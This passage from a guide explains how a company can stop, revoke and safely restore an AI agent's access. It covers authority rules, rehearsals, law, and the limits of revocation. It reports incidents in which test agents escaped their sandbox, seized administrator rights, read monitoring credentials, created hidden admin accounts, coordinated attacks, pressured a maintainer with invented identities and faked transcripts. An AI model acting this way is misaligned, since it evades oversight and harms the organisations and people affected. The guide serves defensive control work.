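As with the tenant-wide block, products and teams may fall back on ordinary application identities, which are harder to see. Entra's audit log marks events that involve agent identities, so after a broad shutdown somebody should look for new application identities whose events lack this mark and ask what they are for.

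To stop all agents temporarily, Microsoft recommends running its three blocking policies in report-only mode before enforcing them. The company won't have time for that during a shutdown at 1:10 a.m., so it can create the policies in advance, leave them in report-only mode, and read the results during a rehearsal to learn what they would block.

### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

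It makes sense to let many people stop the agent and only a few restart it, because a mistaken pause costs much less than a mistaken restart. The company could divide the authority like this:

- The monitoring system may slow the agent or remove its write access.
- The administrator on call and anyone on the finance team may suspend it, without asking a manager.
- The administrator on call may also revoke everything if there are signs of a takeover. In other cases the head of security or a deputy decides.
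- Only the head of security or a deputy may stop all the company's agents.
- Restarting the agent after anything more than a slowdown takes two people, one from finance and one from security.

The company should write down who may trigger the shutdown, with names and phone numbers, and promise not to blame anyone for a false alarm. A clerk who expects trouble for stopping a night's payments will probably ring a colleague first, and each minute of delay costs €4,200.

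### How many companies could do it

Few organisations seem ready for this. In November the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders about their companies' agents on behalf of NewCore, whose chief executive argues that companies should manage agents' owners and credentials in the identity provider. Two in three companies couldn't cut off an agent "in a single move", according to *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026). Most companies let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they work for, and most had at least three sign-in methods. Only a third limited an agent's permissions to its current task.

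In the survey, companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely as other companies to have a switch that shuts an agent down in one step. Zorz notes that the survey can't show whether the owners or the switch came first. Companies that are more careful in general may do both.

Most of the surveyed leaders who felt surest of their controls said they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of these had found one in the past year that the security team hadn't approved or didn't know about. This is a reason to distrust confident answers, and the real share of companies that can stop every agent in one move is probably lower than a third. But a company that needs three moves and has rehearsed them well may be safer than one that has a single button it hasn't tested.

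ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA reports that in Europe, 59% didn't know and 21% said half an hour or less.

ISACA sells training and certificates in AI security, so it also has an interest in these results. The question covered AI systems in general. An auditor who doesn't know the answer may have a colleague who does, but someone who knows it has to be available at night. An hour isn't very fast either, since the invoice agent could pay out €252,000 in that time.

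Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Norton (2026), in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, also notes the lack of testing. Organisations need such a process because AI agents are already linked to security incidents. Livingston (2026), in *The AI agent kill switch problem*, reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to one.

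### A rehearsal for the invoice agent

The company can rehearse first with a copy of the agent. The copy needs its own blueprint with the same settings, so that disabling it can't affect the real agent. It also needs a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. Later rehearsals should use the real agent with small payments to that supplier, because a clean copy won't reveal an old password that somebody left on the real server.

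Three administrators take part, one each for agent identities, the payment service and the gateway. The head of security makes the decisions, and an observer times the rehearsal without helping. In at least one rehearsal, the head of security should tell one administrator not to answer the phone, so that a deputy has to step in.

The observer records when each step happens and compares it with a limit set beforehand. A good run might look like this:

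| Time | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10:00 | The agent starts paying invoices with the wrong bank details | |
| 1:12:00 | The monitoring system raises the alarm | 3 minutes after the first wrong payment |
| 1:12:10 | The payment service refuses the next payment | 30 seconds after the alarm |
| 1:17:00 | An administrator answers the phone | 10 minutes after the alarm |
| 1:21:00 | The administrators have blocked every login and renewal | 15 minutes after the alarm |
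| 1:26:00 | The last service refuses the agent's old tokens | 20 minutes after the alarm |

A small program on the agent's server then tries everything the agent might try:

- It logs in with the agent's own identity, and again through the agent's user account.
- It tries to renew its access to the finance manager's mailbox.
- It presents the tokens from before the shutdown to the mail service, the payment service and every gateway.
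- It tries to reach the accounting database directly, with the old password.
- It asks the supplier checker to finish a job for the invoice agent.

All of these should fail. The observer also checks that a payment the agent queued at 1:09 never reaches the bank, and that the payroll software and the supplier checker's work for purchasing continue as usual.

The rehearsal passes only if the company meets every time limit, every forbidden call fails because of the shutdown, and the bank's records show no payment after 1:12:10. If a call fails for another reason, the team has to repeat that call. A missing record should also count as a failure.

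Passing one rehearsal is weak evidence that the shutdown procedure works. A procedure that fails one time in ten will still pass a single rehearsal 90% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. It would take 29 passes in a row to be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Waking three administrators 29 times would be impractical, but the program can shut down the test copy and try the forbidden calls every night, completing 29 rehearsals in about a month. The company can rehearse the human part a few times a year, and again whenever the agent gets a new tool or an administrator leaves.

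### Restoring access without restoring the fault

After a real shutdown, the quickest way to restart the agent is to enable its login again, and the fault may well come back with it. If a planted instruction in an invoice caused the wrong payments, that invoice is still in the mailbox, and the agent may also have copied the instruction into its saved notes. A safer order is:

1. Find the cause, using logs that the agent can't change.
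2. Remove it. This could mean deleting the planted invoice, clearing the agent's saved notes or correcting a supplier's bank details. If somebody may have stolen a credential, replace it.
3. Compare the agent's payments with the bank's records, and mark which invoices are already paid.
4. Start a new session with read access only, and give the agent the invoices from the night of the fault, along with a harmless copy of whatever caused it. It should propose the right payments.
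5. Restore the payment permission with a low limit, such as five payments a night, and have a person check them in the morning.
6. Raise the limit to normal after several correct nights, and leave out any permission the agent turned out not to need.

The fourth step is the most important, because it tests the repair while the agent can't move any money. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so the team should run the test several times. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should keep only its read access, and the finance staff can make the payments from its list.

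The company should rehearse this part too. If restoring the agent takes two days, people will be slower to stop it next time.

### What the law asks

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't prescribe a method. Revoking access could be part of such a procedure, but an agent that loses access after paying a supplier and before recording the payment is arguably not in a safe state.

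The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the first date covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, while one that screens job applicants normally would be. Subin mentions a bipartisan US bill from the summer that would require AI companies to build shutdown capabilities into their models.

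Revocation may also have a legal effect. Blycha and colleagues argue that it ends an agent's actual authority, which is the authority the company has given it. It doesn't automatically end the agent's apparent authority, which outsiders may rely on because the company has presented the agent as authorised. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case in which a man presented someone as his agent and then became insane. His insanity ended the agent's actual authority, but he was still bound to a trader who didn't know he was insane.

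Suppose the invoice agent has also been confirming orders by email for months. The administrator revokes its access at 1:21, but the mail service doesn't enforce the revocation until 1:26, and at 1:24 the agent confirms an order for €30,000. The supplier has no reason to doubt the message, so the company may have to honour the order.

Blycha and colleagues propose a public register of agents, along with software that checks an agent's authority before each transaction. Contracts could then treat an entry in the register as notice to the other party. Notice to outsiders who haven't signed such a contract would depend on new legislation. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing of the system among the open questions. They also suggest recording both when an agent's authority legally ended and when the agent stopped. The observer's timetable from the rehearsal already has a place for both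 times.

Until something like this exists, the company has to tell people itself. It can keep a list of the suppliers that deal with the agent and a short message ready to send as soon as the login is blocked. It should also read its contracts with those suppliers, since some may require notice before the company withdraws the agent's authority. The company needs the right to suspend the agent immediately, and should negotiate for it before the first alarm.

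## What revoking access cannot stop

Even if every service on the inventory refuses the agent, the company can still come to harm for six reasons. The agent may have done the damage already. It may have access that the company never gave it, or be working somewhere nobody checks. It may control the identity system itself. The issuer may be down when the company needs it. Stopping the agent can also do harm if people depend on its work.

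Two incidents from July 2026 illustrate the first four. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

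The other happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent invented several online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In October AISI published a second account of why the model behaved this way.

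Both organisations had switched off filters that normally block hacking because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agent would do such things. They are useful here because both organisations published how they cut the agents off.

### Harm already done

Revoking an agent's access doesn't bring back money that has reached the wrong account. The company can ask its bank to recall the payment, which may work if the money is still there. It can also write to everyone who received an incorrect email from the agent.

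Data the agent has already read is harder to recover. If the invoice agent has read the finance manager's mailbox, parts of it may now be in the agent's saved notes, the model provider's logs and any messages the agent sent. Deleting the notes removes only one copy. If the mailbox contained passwords, the company also has to change them, because the thieves in the Salesloft case searched stolen data for passwords.

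Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company responded to an attack by revoking and replacing the affected credentials and rebuilding the machines that the attackers had taken over. This kept the agents out, but, according to OpenAI, they had already downloaded four private code repositories.

Limits on quantity work better here than faster revocation. An agent that makes 10 calls a second and gets 100 records each time can read 600,000 records in the ten minutes before anyone raises the alarm. The invoice agent needs only a few hundred a night. If the gateway to the accounting database stops it at 500 records a night, it can leak no more than that from the database, even if nobody notices until morning. The company's own holding queue for payments, described earlier, helps in the same way.

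Some harm will fit under any limit that lets the agent do its job. One email with the wrong attachment may be enough.

### Access the company never granted

The company can revoke only the access it controls and knows about. An agent might find somebody else's key, open an account with an outside service, or use a service that doesn't require a login.

In July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI couldn't revoke them because they belonged to Hugging Face's users. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were behind the break-in.

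At AISI, the agent left instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts, and later agents used them. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, and also disabled internal access to its most capable models. These steps did not affect the accounts, which AISI had no power to revoke. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there.

OpenAI's agents also worked through an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says the application required no login, while Willison describes a weak key. Either way, OpenAI had not granted this access, so it could not revoke it. METR reports that Hugging Face had to ask Modal to shut the agents out.

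The most useful extra safeguard is a short list of places the agent's machine may contact, enforced by network equipment the agent can't change. The invoice agent needs to contact its issuer, its model, the mail service, the payment service and one gateway. If the list contained only those five, the agent couldn't reach GitHub or Modal directly, so a stray key for either would be of little use to it.

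The company must also consider what those five can reach in turn. The agents in OpenAI's tests had no direct internet access, but they got out through a software repository they were supposed to use. A mail service could be a similar gap, since an agent can open many kinds of account with only an email address. The company can restrict whom the agent can email and watch the agent's mailbox for messages that confirm new accounts.

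The company should also search its own files for forgotten keys and keep a list of security contacts at its main suppliers. But it can't search everyone else's files. If a stranger has published a working password, the company can only report it and wait for the owner to act.

### Activity that passes no check

A service can refuse only the requests it receives. If the invoice agent has copied a year's invoices to its own server, it can keep reading and rewriting them there without any token, as long as it can reach a model. If the model runs on the same server, the agent doesn't need a network connection either.

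Stopping an agent's computation requires control of the machine it runs on. Whoever runs the server can end the program, disconnect the server and wipe it, preferably from a management system that the agent's own account can't use. AISI ended the program and disconnected the server, and these steps matter more for stopping computation than revoking tokens does. Giving each agent its own small machine makes this easier, because wiping it then affects nothing else.

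Revoking access can also miss copies of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down everything using the family of models mainly responsible for the attack. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. If a developer can take six extra days to find a copy of its own unreleased model, other companies should expect to miss some of their agents too.

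Many models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, where nobody else can switch them off. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A company could download such a model in advance so that its investigation doesn't depend on a provider's filters.

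Revocation still has some value against a copy. Someone who runs the same model with the invoice agent's instructions has a similar agent but not its tokens, so the payment service will refuse it. The company needs the same defences against a copy run by someone else as against any other outside attacker.

### An agent that controls the identity system

Revocation works only if the agent can't reverse it. An agent with administrative power over the system that issues its credentials can create a new account as soon as somebody disables the old one. It may also be able to restore its own permissions or lock out the people trying to stop it. Disabling most of its accounts isn't enough, because the agent can use one remaining administrator account to recreate the others.

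Revoking credentials does not fix other flaws that agents can use to gain access. On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the software repository. They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a new repository. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents in new runs had outside access again. OpenAI attributes this to other flaws in the software, so revocation may well have worked for the credentials it covered.

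On 19 July agents using a different model regained administrator rights over the repository, with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The next day staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also blocked the tests completely and started rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July OpenAI stopped running the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

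The evidence for this limit comes almost entirely from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of the METR investigation, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says nobody from outside has investigated the events of 19 July. A company has little reason to invent failures like these, but it might leave some out.

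Never giving an agent administrative rights is necessary but wouldn't have been enough here, because OpenAI's agents took rights that nobody had given them. Several further measures make this harder:

- Agents' machines have no network route to the issuer's administration pages.
- The key that signs tokens stays in hardware that never releases it.
- A new administrator account needs approval from a second person, on a separate device.
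- Somebody outside the identity team gets an alert about every new administrator.
- The company keeps an offline list of its real administrators, to compare with the accounts it finds after an incident.

If an agent gains control of the issuer, the company should stop relying on it. An administrator can still disconnect the agent's machines and ask the payment provider to suspend the account, since neither step depends on the issuer. The company then has to rebuild the issuer on clean machines, delete every account that isn't on the offline list, and change the signing key, which logs out every person and program.

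Even then, the company can't be certain it found everything, because the agent may have altered the records. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. A separate log on a system that neither the agent nor the issuer's administrators can change would reduce the doubt.

### When the issuer is down

Suppose the issuer fails at 1:10 a.m., just as the administrator tries to disable the invoice agent, and comes back at 4:10. The payment service normally checks every token with the issuer. During the outage it gets no answer, so it has to follow a rule that somebody chose in advance.

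If it refuses every request, the wrong payments stop at 1:10, but so does everything else that relies on a lookup, including payroll and the company's other agents. If the administrators log in through the same issuer, they may not be able to reach the controls at the other services.

Suppose the system that records revoked access fails. If services still accept tokens that were valid before the failure, even after they expire, everyone can keep working. But an agent that pays invoices also keeps paying, because nobody can record that its access has ended. Over three hours, it makes 180 payments totalling €756,000.

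A service that checks only signatures faces the same choice once the tokens expire.

| Rule during the outage | The faulty invoice agent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | Stops at 1:10 | Can't work until 4:10 |
| Accept old tokens | Pays until 4:10 | Can work if they were already logged in |
| Accept old tokens for reading, refuse payments | Can read orders but can't pay | Can read, but payments wait |

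The average cost doesn't settle the matter. Take the earlier company with 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on a given day, and assume that each could do as much damage as the invoice agent. The chance that one of them goes wrong during a three-hour outage is:

```
1,000 × 1/10,000 × 3/24 = 1.25%
```

If an agent goes wrong at a random moment in a three-hour outage, it has 90 minutes left on average, enough to make €378,000 of payments. Averaged over all outages, including those in which no agent goes wrong, accepting old tokens costs about €4,700 per outage. Refusing all 1,000 agents for three hours costs €6,000 if an hour of an agent's work is worth €2, so accepting old tokens looks slightly cheaper.

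But the comparison reverses if the chance of a harmful agent rises from 1.25% to 1.6%. That chance could easily be higher during an outage than on an ordinary day. OpenAI's software repository went down on 4 July under heavy use by the agents that had taken it over. An outage may be a sign that an agent is already misbehaving, which is a good reason to refuse payments and other irreversible actions until the issuer is back online.

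Accepting old tokens for a limited time seems reasonable for reading data, unless the data is sensitive. The company can also run a second issuer elsewhere, provided it receives every revocation the first one records. Each important service should have its own block list and an emergency administrator account that works without the issuer. The administrator could then block the invoice agent at the payment service at 1:21, whatever rule applies to everyone else.

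A backup issuer can have the same fault that brought down the original. Somebody also has to update the separate block lists by hand. When the original issuer comes back online, the administrator should disable the faulty agent before letting any agents log in.

### When stopping the agent does harm

The invoice agent is easy to stop because suppliers can wait a day. Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a vaccine store, and an administrator revokes its access just after it has switched the cooling off to defrost the equipment. The service correctly refuses the agent's next command, which would have switched the cooling back on.

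Whether to cut off access first or arrange a replacement first depends on which costs less. If the faulty agent causes €500 of damage a minute, and an unprepared stop would spoil €60,000 of vaccines, arranging a replacement first is cheaper as long as it takes less than two hours. The administrator probably won't know either figure at 1:10 a.m., so the company has to estimate them beforehand.

A better solution is equipment that can run without the agent. For example, if an ordinary thermostat takes over whenever it has had no valid command for five minutes, an administrator can cut the agent off immediately. The thermostat has to work without the agent's login or network connection. For work that a simple device can't do, the company needs trained staff or a second system, and it should practise the handover during its rehearsals.

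Some work can't be stopped safely, or can be only at certain times. If an agent has moved half of a hospital's patients to a new appointment system, there will be problems whatever the administrator decides. The company can divide such work into smaller steps that each end in a usable state, or decide not to give it to an agent. Staff who haven't done the job for a year may also struggle to take over, even with good instructions.

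Neither of the July incidents tested this limit. The agents were taking part in experiments, and the public didn't depend on their work.

### Highly capable agents

A more general objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would defeat any switch. The defenders have to close every gap, while the agent needs to find only one. It can also try many times. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

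```
1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%
```

If the agents can share what they find, one success is enough for all of them. The chance that at least one succeeds might be lower than if their attempts were independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same things.

OpenAI's experience between 5 and 19 July gives this objection some support, and newer models may be harder to contain. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. noze reports that Cotra felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that commenters disputed this. Her personal judgement doesn't imply that every switch must fail.

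Outside enforcement doesn't need the agent's consent. METR's investigation contains good evidence for this. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, though it couldn't establish why.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One agent noticed that its token had expired, considered making a new one, and decided to wait. Another thought the errors meant the service was overloaded. A third told the others that its key no longer worked. These agents belonged to a group that had just taken over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but they could not make the service accept an invalid key. The evidence would be stronger if the coordinators had still been running, since they might have organised a response.

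The July events only partly support the assumptions each side has to make. Anyone who concludes that no switch can work must assume that the agent can always reach a gap, that it finds the gap before anyone acts, and that the operator has no control left beyond the agent's reach. The third assumption was false at OpenAI, where staff could still block the tests and shut down the models.

The reply holds only if every harmful action has to pass an outside check, and the agent can't change the check or give itself new credentials. This was true of the keys that Hugging Face revoked, but not of OpenAI's software repository. People also have to notice in time and use the switch. On 27 June, a week before the outage, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity in the repository, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

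So the reply seems right as long as the agent can't reach the controls. A more capable agent can probably reach more of them, which makes revocation alone a weaker safeguard. It also makes independence between safeguards more important, as OpenAI itself concludes. Suppose a company can stop an agent by revoking its access, disconnecting the network or shutting down the machine, and each method fails 5% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. If one stolen administrator account can disable all three, they might fail together once in 20.

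The company should therefore extend the separation of administrators to its network and machines. It also needs a deadline for using these controls when nobody is sure what is happening. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a test if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, and it is working on a system that ends the test if nobody responds. The same rule would suit most agents that can do serious damage, with a much shorter limit for the invoice agent.
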